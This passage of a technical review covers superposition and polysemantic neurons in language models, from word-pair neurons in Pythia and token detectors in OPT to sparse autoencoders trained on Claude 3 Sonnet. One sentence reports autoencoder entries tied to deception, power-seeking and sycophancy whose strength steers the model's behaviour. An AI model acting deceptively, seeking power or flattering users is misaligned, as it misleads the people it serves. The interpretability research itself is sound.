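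Compared with other neurons in the same layer, these universal neurons typically had large weights and strongly negative biases. They were usually silent and occasionally very active, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons. So the supposed signature of superposition also appears in the neurons that look least polysemantic. The two papers don't flatly contradict each other, since the first compares layers and the second compares neurons within a layer. The appendix's construction even predicts monosemantic neurons with these weights, as long as the residual stream is crowded. The signature is therefore a poor guide to whether the neurons themselves are polysemantic.

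### From three neurons to superposition

Proving superposition would require finding more features than neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. They tested 21 word pairs, far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B, so finding three neurons that jointly detect one word pair doesn't prove superposition.

They consider it obvious that the features outnumber the neurons, because a model can handle so many word sequences, facts and names. They argue that GPT-3 has 5 million neurons and probably has information about more people than that. If each person had a separate feature, at least one layer would have to represent more features than it has neurons. But nobody had counted how many people the model represents, and it might represent many of them as combinations of a first name, a surname and a few general properties.

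Researchers could roughly estimate how many word pairs a layer responds to. If the average neuron responds to r pairs and the average pair activates s neurons, the layer responds to r/s pairs per neuron. With r = 200 and s = 20, a layer of 8,192 neurons would respond to about 82,000 pairs. Researchers would still have to check that a linear readout can recover each pair separately. The wide variety of triggers for neurons like number 111 suggests that r is large, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure r or s for a whole layer.

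"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested whether the features might be misaligned with the neurons. For each word pair, it compared the 50 best neurons in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B with the 50 best axes after randomly mixing the activations. The neurons detected the word pairs better, so the layer's own axes matter. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the 50 also scored well. In a related test, the probes' error fell steadily as k, the number of neurons they could use, increased, and then levelled off. The point where it levelled off may indicate how many neurons the layer uses for a pair. The comparison with random axes makes a purely random orientation of the features unlikely, but the layer could still have fewer features than neurons, with the features partly aligned to the neurons.

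Composition is a more serious problem, because it can give the same probing results as superposition. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a living female soccer player. A model might have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe for the combined feature would do badly with one neuron and well with all three, even though the model would have only three features, each with its own neuron.

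Each of the three "social security" neurons responds more strongly to the full phrase than to most phrases with only one of its words. This is evidence against the simplest arrangement, in which one neuron detects that the previous word is "social" and another that the current word is "security". A linear probe could add those two activations and set a threshold, even if nothing in the layer had combined the words. The data are also evidence against a set of neurons for separate varieties of the feature, such as one for each sport in the case of athletes, because usually only one of those neurons would fire at a time.

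It is harder to rule out that each neuron detects some broader property of the phrase, such as a connection with government benefits. All the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for word pairs had higher recall than precision, meaning that they caught most real cases but also fired for other things. They point out that such a neuron could be polysemantic or could detect a more general feature. A general feature seems far-fetched for neuron 111, because it would have to cover mathematics, international treaties and German words for beauty, but this is evidence about only one neuron in the layer.

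The probes also do not show that later layers add up these three neurons as the researchers did. One could test this by switching off the neurons and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting what follows "social security". Gurnee and colleagues ran tests of this kind on some other neurons, but for the word pairs they relied on the weight signature as supporting evidence. All seven models came from the same family and learned from the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence about other designs.

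### Neurons reserved for single words

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about early layers in another model family, Meta's OPT, which ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active, and the researchers only had to record which neurons were active for which tokens.

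In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text, and Voita and colleagues called these neurons dead. Among the rest they found many token detectors. A token detector fires at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens is present, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. The tokens are mostly variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens.

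Voita and colleagues explain this by the number of concepts per neuron. They argue that early layers handle simple patterns such as individual words, which are few enough that some can have their own neurons. Later layers handle a much larger range of meanings, so concepts have to share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had instead placed most of the sharing in the early layers.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than the two explanations. Token detectors make up only about 0.2% of OPT-66B's roughly 2.4 million neurons. A layer can contain a few neurons for common words and many shared ones for rarer sequences, as toy networks often did. The argument that simple patterns are few is also much stronger for 50,000 tokens than for the 2.5 billion possible pairs of them. When Voita and colleagues searched for detectors of three-token sequences, they let a single detector respond to up to 50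 different sequences. A neuron that responds to 50 unrelated phrases would therefore have counted as a detector, but Gurnee and colleagues would have called it polysemantic.

The 95% rule also leaves room for a token detector to represent other features. The search for these detectors used about 5 million tokens of text. If a word makes up one token in 10,000, its detector fires about 500 times for that word and can fire about 26 times for other things, which could include several very rare features. The GPT-2 study found many neurons in the first two layers that respond to the same word. One explanation it offers is that these near-duplicates differ in the rare features they also represent. Their weights were rarely identical, which fits that explanation but would also fit a group of neurons whose separate errors average out.

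The dead neurons are harder to explain with superposition. If neurons are so scarce that features have to share them, it is odd for most of a layer to be dead. Voita and colleagues note that these neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. They may also have stopped learning during training, because a ReLU neuron that is always off receives no gradient. Features could then share the remaining neurons partly because training left the others unused, in addition to any real shortage.

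Small design choices can also affect how early neurons behave. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons, and its early neurons are far less selective than those in the other models. Unlike them, it applies normalization after each block instead of before it. It is therefore risky to generalize from any single model family, including Pythia.

### How early layers assemble words

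Later research has concentrated on how early layers process words split into several tokens, which researchers call detokenization. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the term comes from 2022 work that used it to explain how a model's first layers turned such words into a representation of their meaning. The 2025 paper found signs of the process in a model's weights, without running the model on any text.

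In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the activations at a word's last token represent the whole word. They split words that Meta's 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 normally receives as one token, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they then found the vocabulary entry closest to the activations at the last token. By layer 15, this entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases, so the model had evidently reconstructed the word from its pieces.

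Words that always take several tokens have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the last token's activations into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word twice. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word in 64% of cases. It never produced about 23% of the words, whichever layer the activations came from.

These results support the idea that early layers build a vocabulary larger than the tokenizer's. If each word in it has its own direction, the model could easily need more directions than the 4,096 dimensions of its residual stream. But the repetition test doesn't show that each word has its own direction, because the model might also be able to write "unhappiness" by composition, from activations that recorded only the three tokens "un", "h" and "appiness". The artificially split words are better evidence, because their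 activations came to resemble the entry for the whole word.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out which parts of Llama 2 assemble words from their pieces. They also split single-token words, and they measured success by how closely the activations near the end of the model matched those for the unsplit word. With 1 as a perfect match, "po" + "or" scored 0.91 and "err" + "or" only 0.48. They then ran the model on the unsuccessful split, replacing one component's output with its output from the successful one. If the activations moved towards those for "poor", that component carried information needed to build the word.

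Busigin and Pinter ran this test on thousands of pairs of words. When the two words had the same last token, such as "poor" and "error", replacing the attention output in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. When they had the same first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", replacing the attention output closed only 1%, while replacing the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on information about the earlier token, and the MLP layer combines it with the current one. For ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't need to be assembled, the same attention replacement had only about an eighth of the effect.

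The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The process took between one and five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens. It took between five and ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Pythia uses rotary encoding, so these results agree well with Gurnee and colleagues' finding of word-pair neurons in layers 1 to 3.

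This provides some of the causal evidence that the probes lacked, since changing an MLP layer's output changes which word the rest of the model represents. But it is evidence about the layer as a whole, and doesn't show how many neurons serve each word or how many words share a neuron. Busigin and Pinter also varied the strength of the MLP output, and the match improved smoothly as they raised it from zero to its normal level. They conclude that the layer doesn't look words up one by one. However, neurons that work like switches for particular words could have produced the same smooth curve, because Busigin and Pinter scaled the output after the neurons had responded.

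Their method also works only for words that have a single-token version to compare with, which excludes rare words, most names and phrases like "social security". For those, one could apply the same replacement to individual neurons. If the three neurons found by Gurnee and colleagues do what the probes suggest, replacing their activations for "national security" with those for "social security" should make the model more likely to predict words like "benefits".

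## Middle and later layers: dedicated neurons and scattered facts

The Pythia models whose early neurons respond to many unrelated word pairs also contain neurons that seem to have just one meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found most of these in the middle layers. These neurons track what kind of text the model is processing, such as French, patent documents or code in the programming language Go.

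### Neurons for French, Go and patents

To find these context neurons, the researchers used European Parliament speeches in several languages, source files in different programming languages, and passages from different parts of Pythia's training data. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage, then trained probes limited to one neuron to recognize the kind of text. A neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average on French passages, so they checked the best neurons token by token. These neurons were active on nearly all kinds of token in the right context and on few outside it.

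Such neurons help distinguish identical words in different contexts. Many programming languages use the word "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B responds to it only in Go code.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they fixed a neuron's activation at zero and measured the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

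This is causal evidence, which the word-pair probes didn't provide. But the larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect of removing one was about 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the numbers are consistent with many neurons in the larger model carrying information about French. Gurnee and colleagues describe how this could happen with capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and online posts that use capitals for shouting.

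### Why French might earn its own neuron

Frequency is probably part of the explanation. Suppose 1% of tokens are in French and "social security" occurs once in 100,000 tokens. If the two shared a neuron, it would fire for French 1,000 times for every occurrence of the phrase, and later layers would have to correct all those false signals.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because a feature that is on 1% of the time is still sparse by the standards of the toy networks. In the calculation based on Scherlis and colleagues, such a feature shared dimensions unless it was about 2.5 times as important as the others. The French feature is probably unusually important, since it affects the prediction of every word in a French passage.

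The French feature also stays active throughout a passage while other features turn on and off. A French passage may be about law, contain numbers and mention people, so a neuron shared between French and any of those features would often have to represent both at once. Word pairs are much easier to combine in the same neurons because only one pair can end at a given token.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for context neurons because of this reasoning, so finding them counts as a successful, though loose, prediction. Some context features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, as one would expect if small models have too few neurons to set one aside for each of these features.

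### One meaning is hard to prove

Gurnee and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. One difficulty is deciding what counts as French or as code. Their French neuron also fires on French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments, which are part of a program but are usually in ordinary English.

Rare features are a bigger problem. Suppose the French neuron also detects something that occurs in one out of 100,000 non-French tokens, and that switching the neuron off doubles the loss on those tokens. If their loss is otherwise typical, the average loss on non-French text rises by only 0.001%. So even if an ablation leaves other text "almost unaffected", the neuron could still have a second meaning, or even hundreds more.

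A high probe score can't rule out that a neuron also responds to something else. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The others came from section titles, which are closely related in meaning. Most tokens aren't titles of any kind, so a random sample of tokens outside paper titles contained few section titles. In another case, a neuron that seemed to detect hockey players responded to Canadian things in general.

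### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues found "universal" neurons in GPT-2, which fire on the same inputs in every copy of the model even though the copies started from different random weights. These neurons are therefore unlikely to be accidents of initialization. The researchers expected them to be monosemantic more often than other neurons, and hoped to use their number to estimate how many neurons can be understood on their own.

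"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" matched each neuron in one copy of a model to the neuron in each of four other copies whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. As a control, the study repeated the search after randomly mixing each layer's neurons. A neuron counted as universal if its average correlation exceeded the control's by more than 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons met this threshold in medium-sized GPT-2 and in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and 4.2% did in small GPT-2.

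These figures are a poor estimate of how many neurons are monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold, and the test penalizes features that one copy splits among more neurons than another does. Suppose one copy has a single French neuron, and another has n neurons that divide the French tokens equally among themselves. The correlation between the single neuron and each of the n neurons is about 1/√n. With n = 4 it is 0.5 before subtracting the control, so the single French neuron fails the test even though all five neurons respond only to French.

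The neurons that failed usually had inputs with a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A sum of many small, independent influences produces this shape. That fits neurons shared by many features in superposition, but it would also fit a layer whose features are few but don't line up with its neurons.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. The models depend on these neurons, since switching them off significantly increased the loss.

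### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

Facts about individual people are better candidates for superposition than French, because there are many of them and each is rarely relevant. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls such facts.

The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, narrowed this to whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They gave the model an example about golf, followed by an athlete's name, and let it predict the sport. They kept 1,500 athletes whose correct sport the model gave a probability above 50%. As with "social security", the model usually has to combine two tokens, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player.

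They then removed parts of the model to see which ones it needed, and arrived at three stages:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name to the position of the surname.
2. The MLP layers from 2 to 6 turn the combined name into activations from which a linear readout can recover the sport.
3. Attention, mainly one component in layer 16, carries the sport to the end of the prompt.

The researchers replaced the third stage with a fixed linear readout built from the model's own weights, and it still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. When they also removed most of the attention and stopped after layer 6, it was right for 85%.

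Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, so the lookup happens in the first quarter of the model, where the weight signature had suggested the most superposition. By the middle layers, the sport is an ordinary linear feature. The remaining question was how five MLP layers, with 51,200 neurons in total, match so many names with the right sport.

### Looking for the facts in single neurons

Google DeepMind's researchers tested two hypotheses. According to the simpler one, each neuron recognizes several full names, and each name activates several neurons, as in the scheme for word pairs. A neuron for Michael Jordan would compute ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present, and immediately add everything the model has stored about him. The experiments contradicted three predictions of this hypothesis:

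- **The layers should work independently.** But performance dropped when the researchers replaced one layer's contribution to a later layer with its average value, especially for contributions from layer 2.
- **The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person.** The researchers switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for those on the years of his NBA draft and one of his Olympic Games.
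- **The neurons that pass on the sport should also combine the names.** To measure this, the researchers took a neuron's value for "Michael Jordan", subtracted its values for names with only "Michael" or only "Jordan", and added its value for names with neither. The result is 0 if the neuron merely adds up the names and 1 if it fires only for the combination. In the typical neuron, its own nonlinear function accounted for only about 23% of the effect, so earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

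The other hypothesis is that those earlier layers give each full name a code unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a part with it, and later layers look up the sport from the code. The researchers called this "hash and lookup", after hash functions, which turn data into codes that look random. Distinct codes would prevent an error that can arise from scoring the parts of a name separately. Suppose a basketball neuron adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname and fires when the total exceeds 1. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, their combined total is more than 2. The made-up names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same four parts and therefore the same combined total, so the neuron must fire for at least one of them too.

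A probe's accuracy in predicting the sport of athletes it hadn't been trained on improved fairly steadily from layer to layer, with the clearest jump between layers 4 and 5. If the codes were arbitrary, the probe couldn't have predicted these athletes' sports until the lookup began. The MLP layers also responded more strongly to real athletes' names than to new combinations of their first names and surnames, whereas with arbitrary codes they would respond to both alike. However, most of the MLP layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards making a full name's code independent of its parts, which supported the hypothesis. The researchers rejected the strict version of the hypothesis and found a looser one very hard to falsify.

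They did find one meaningful neuron, in layer 5, which is generally more active for baseball players. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron is probably not monosemantic, because it also fires on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". One reader suggested that "goal" might be a sign that a text isn't about American football, which the neuron also makes the model less likely to predict. The neuron's response to "goal" could therefore be either a second meaning or part of the first.

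The study shows that a simple fact can depend on many neurons in several layers, which fits superposition but doesn't prove it. The five layers have 34 times as many neurons as the study had athletes, so the model could have used a separate neuron for each athlete. Training might also spread a lookup over many neurons because nothing rewards using fewer. The usual definition of neuron superposition compares the features and neurons of a single layer, so it is unclear how to apply it to a computation that spans five layers.

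### Small circuits in larger models

Two studies from 2026 make neurons look more useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". (This is a different Arora from the one who wrote the word-vector paper.) They found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to make this choice. When they set all the other MLP neurons to their average values, the model's preference for the correct verb stayed almost intact. Setting these 200 to their average values instead nearly removed it.

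They also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One group of neurons appeared to represent Texas, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model output the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could usually switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

Finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic, because the same neurons could take part in many other tasks. If every task needed 200 neurons of its own, the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons would be enough for only about 2,300 tasks. The model can presumably do far more than that, so tasks probably share neurons. They could share them because the neurons are polysemantic or because the tasks have ordinary features in common, such as "this noun is plural".

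*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using many more units, called features, few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, many of these features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. These copies accounted for almost none of the transcoders' activity in early layers but more than half of it from the middle of the model onwards. The pattern was less clear in a Qwen model, whose transcoders were weak.

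A copied neuron could still have several meanings, because copying neurons is an obvious way to imitate a layer whether or not each has a single meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore also used an automated test of whether the inputs that activate a neuron belong together. In layer 22, about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled the whole range.

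In one example of those weaker activations, the model had to translate the Russian word for "red". No single neuron in layer 22 represented that colour, but three polysemantic neurons were active, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner signal for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity, though they are unsure whether the model itself represents the combined feature.

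The gated MLPs in modern models such as Gemma and Llama also complicate the count of features. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums (after applying a nonlinear function to one of them) and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Different input directions usually produce the two signs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features. If the signs represent unrelated things, much like the opposite pairs in the toy networks, a layer of 10,240 neurons could represent 20,480 features, which would already be superposition by the usual definition.

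### Does superposition increase or decrease with depth?

Studies of different networks disagree about where neurons mix the most features, but they also measured different things:

| Network | What the researchers measured | Layers that seemed most mixed |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Whether a neuron responds to unrelated images | Later |
| OPT | Whether a neuron detects particular tokens or phrases | Later |
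| Pythia | Input weights and biases | First quarter |
| Gemma 3 4B | Whether transcoders copy a neuron | Early |

The results for InceptionV1 and Pythia are compatible. People judged InceptionV1's neurons by the images that activate them, a direct but subjective test of polysemanticity. The weight signature in Pythia shows how neurons pick features out of the residual stream, and even a monosemantic neuron can have it. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so a high value of the signature might not mean the same thing in that model. The result for Gemma is also indirect, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the number of copied neurons in early layers depends on how the transcoder was trained.

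Sparsity could still explain both trends, as Elhage and colleagues suggested, if the rarest features are in the late layers of an image classifier and the early layers of a language model. Context neurons fit this idea because they show that the middle layers of a language model also represent broad, common properties. Testing the idea would require measuring how rare the features in each layer are. It would also help to apply the same test to every layer of both kinds of network, using the whole range of activations.

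Less is known about the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues found many late neurons in GPT-2 that make a coherent set of tokens more or less likely. One lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually refer to years. Neurons that suppress tokens are typically in later layers than those that promote them. Other neurons change the overall confidence of the predictions instead of favouring particular tokens.

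A neuron with a clear effect on the output may still respond to unrelated inputs. The year neuron might respond to prices, page numbers and street addresses, which have little in common except that a year would be the wrong continuation. One could call it polysemantic because of its inputs or monosemantic because of its effect. Late neurons could also write to the residual stream in overlapping directions, since the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The weight signature would miss this overlap because it covers only the weights through which neurons read from the residual stream.

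## Sparse autoencoders: many more readable directions than neurons

Before 2022, researchers had no practical way to list or count the features in a layer of a language model. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained approximation of sparse coding, let them try because it can learn from billions of activations. SAEs have produced far more readable directions (ones for which people can say what activates them) than the layer has neurons. This demonstrates superposition only if those directions are features of the model.

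### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into n numbers, one for each entry on the list:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

The weights eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ are learned, and n is usually much larger than the number of neurons. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

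x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Training minimizes

|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight λ.

Without the penalty, infinitely many descriptions fit the same vector equally well. The three colour directions in the plane add up to zero, so red at 1 and green at 1 give the same vector as red at 1.5, green at 1.5 and blue at 0.5. The strengths add up to 2 in the first description and 3.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which uses fewer colours. The penalty also makes strengths too small. If a single entry has to rebuild the number 2 and λ is 1, the loss (2 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 1.5 instead of 2.

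Papers usually call the entries "features" or "latents". "Entry" is safer because it doesn't imply that the network itself represents the property.

If the superposition hypothesis is right and a layer of 512 neurons represents thousands of features, a longer list of directions should keep adding new features. If the layer instead represents at most 512 features that don't line up with individual neurons, 512 directions should be enough, and extra entries should go unused or duplicate others.

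The encoder's simplicity is an advantage. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, worried that stronger algorithms might recover features the model itself can't access. The encoder computes each SAE entry with one weighted sum and a ReLU, which is about what a neuron in the next layer could compute. So an entry that works comes with a simple readout, which the atoms of the word vectors lacked.

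### A test with known directions

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, first tested whether an SAE could recover directions that were already known. For their interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about five of these directions, each multiplied by a random strength. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

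The researchers scored each SAE by matching every true direction with the most similar learned direction and averaging the cosine similarities. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many learned directions as there were true ones. This somewhat surprised the researchers. When the penalty was too weak, however, the SAE could reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions, so a small reconstruction error doesn't show that the learned directions are right.

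In a real model the true features are unknown, so the three researchers looked for other signs that a list was the right length. On the synthetic data, lists that were too long had unused entries, and lists of about the right length agreed with each other. But when they trained SAEs on the MLP layers of a language model with 31 million parameters, even the longest lists had no unused entries, and lists of different lengths often disagreed. They reported "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream has 256 dimensions.

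One of the three later regretted publishing that number because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected that the SAEs needed more training. He also regretted dividing the penalty by the number of entries, which weakened it for long lists. On the synthetic data, a weaker penalty left fewer entries unused, so this choice alone might explain why no unused entries appeared in the language model.

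### Seven entries for every neuron

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had first tried to train models without superposition. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose there are four equally common features, A to D, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token perfectly but must otherwise give equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Since this is another way for polysemanticity to arise without superposition, counting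 features became more important than finding more examples of mixed neurons.

For that count they used a small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with lists of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and studied a list of 4,096 most closely. Of those entries, 168 were never active in a large sample, and 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Excluding these left 3,636 entries, about seven per neuron.

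One of the paper's authors then rated entries and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, so a few coherent top examples weren't enough for a neuron to score well. He scored each on how well one explanation fitted those examples and the tokens that the neuron or entry made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't guess what it represented. The median score for entries was 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

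Only 162 entries and neurons were rated, all by one person with a stake in the result. A larger automated test also favoured the entries, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a description of each entry or neuron, and a model then used the description to predict which tokens that entry or neuron would make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

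### An entry for Arabic script

One entry responds to text in Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Among the tokens on which the entry is most weakly active, only 25% are Arabic script, so its weak activations may have other meanings. The entry also does not respond to some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which has a separate entry in the list.

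No single neuron shows this feature. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for each neuron and found only one in Arabic script across the whole layer. The entry's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activations are most similar to the entry's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

To test whether the model uses this direction, they subtracted it from the activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the entry at its highest observed value, it continued in Arabic script instead of counting. This agreement is an independent check because the SAE was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the predictions.

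A second transformer, trained from different initial random weights, yielded similar entries. The Arabic entry's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of its counterpart in the second model. Across the list, the median correlation between an entry and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The longer lists also contained an entry for "prime factors", one of the word pairs that Gurnee and colleagues had traced to polysemantic neurons in Pythia.

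The Arabic entry is good evidence that a model can use a readable direction that isn't a neuron. On its own it doesn't show superposition, because a layer with only 512 features could also contain such a direction if those features didn't line up with its neurons. The argument for superposition depends on the other 3,635 entries.

### Pythia's residual stream and InceptionV1's curves

At about the same time, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, applied SAEs to Pythia in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Using automated scoring, they found the entries easier to interpret than directions from other methods. They also studied a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". With the SAE, they could trace changes in the model's answer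 to more specific directions than with earlier decompositions.

The comparison with other methods is evidence that features are sparse, since a method that looks for sparse directions finds more readable ones. It is weaker evidence about how many features there are, because looking for sparse directions could also work better in a layer with fewer features than dimensions.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the image classifier that had inspired the superposition hypothesis. Earlier work had found a family of neurons that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. An SAE trained on the same part of the layer found entries that filled several of these gaps. It also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations into three entries, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton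 suspected that the entry for both was an error. When she trained more SAEs with a stronger penalty, this entry became weaker and the two single-curve entries became stronger.

The new curve detectors need not be additional features, however. A curve's orientation is an angle θ, and a network can record an angle with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A detector for curves at angle φ can then compute

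cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ,

subtract a constant and apply a ReLU, so that it responds only near φ. An SAE with enough entries could put 8 or 80 such detectors around the circle, although the network would have used only two dimensions. Gorton presented her results as examples and didn't claim to have tested them systematically. In later SAEs trained on the whole layer, many entries drew on parts of it that the first ones had excluded.

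### Millions of entries in Claude 3 Sonnet

A model with a single MLP layer is much simpler than a commercial one, so Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of early 2024. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The largest SAE had about 34 million entries. They counted an entry as unused if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

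| Entries in the list | Unused | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic didn't publish the model's size, so outsiders can't work out the number of entries per dimension. But residual streams in published models have thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions, and even the shortest of these lists has many more entries than that.

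Many entries were surprisingly abstract. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others respond to the same idea in several languages, or to both insecure code and discussions of it. Templeton and colleagues report that changing an entry's strength steers the model's behaviour in ways that fit the entry's description, including for entries connected with deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias.

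They also found that the rarer a concept is, the longer the list must be to include it. One would expect this if the model represents a great many rare features, but it also follows from how SAEs work, since an entry for a common concept reduces the average error more than an entry for a rare one.

Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether it faithfully captures the model's computations.

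### The researcher chooses the length of the list

An SAE with 34 million entries doesn't show that the model has 34 million features, or even 11.7 million, because the researchers picked the number before training. The result would be more convincing if the SAE stopped improving at some length. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Five of them show the pattern:

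| Entries in the list | Active per token | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

The error falls more slowly as the list grows, but it never levels off in a way that would suggest the list is complete.

Unused entries don't indicate the right dictionary length either. They did on Conjecture's synthetic data, but Bricken and colleagues reset unused entries during training to give them a new use, so the number that remain depends partly on that procedure. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number in their SAEs. An entry can also look unused because its feature is too rare to appear in the sample.

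Longer lists also divide old entries into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' shortest list had one entry that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their list of 4,096 entries had three for base64. The first responded mainly to letters and the second mainly to digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded its strongest examples, which contained ordinary text. The list of 16,384 entries had even more entries for base64.

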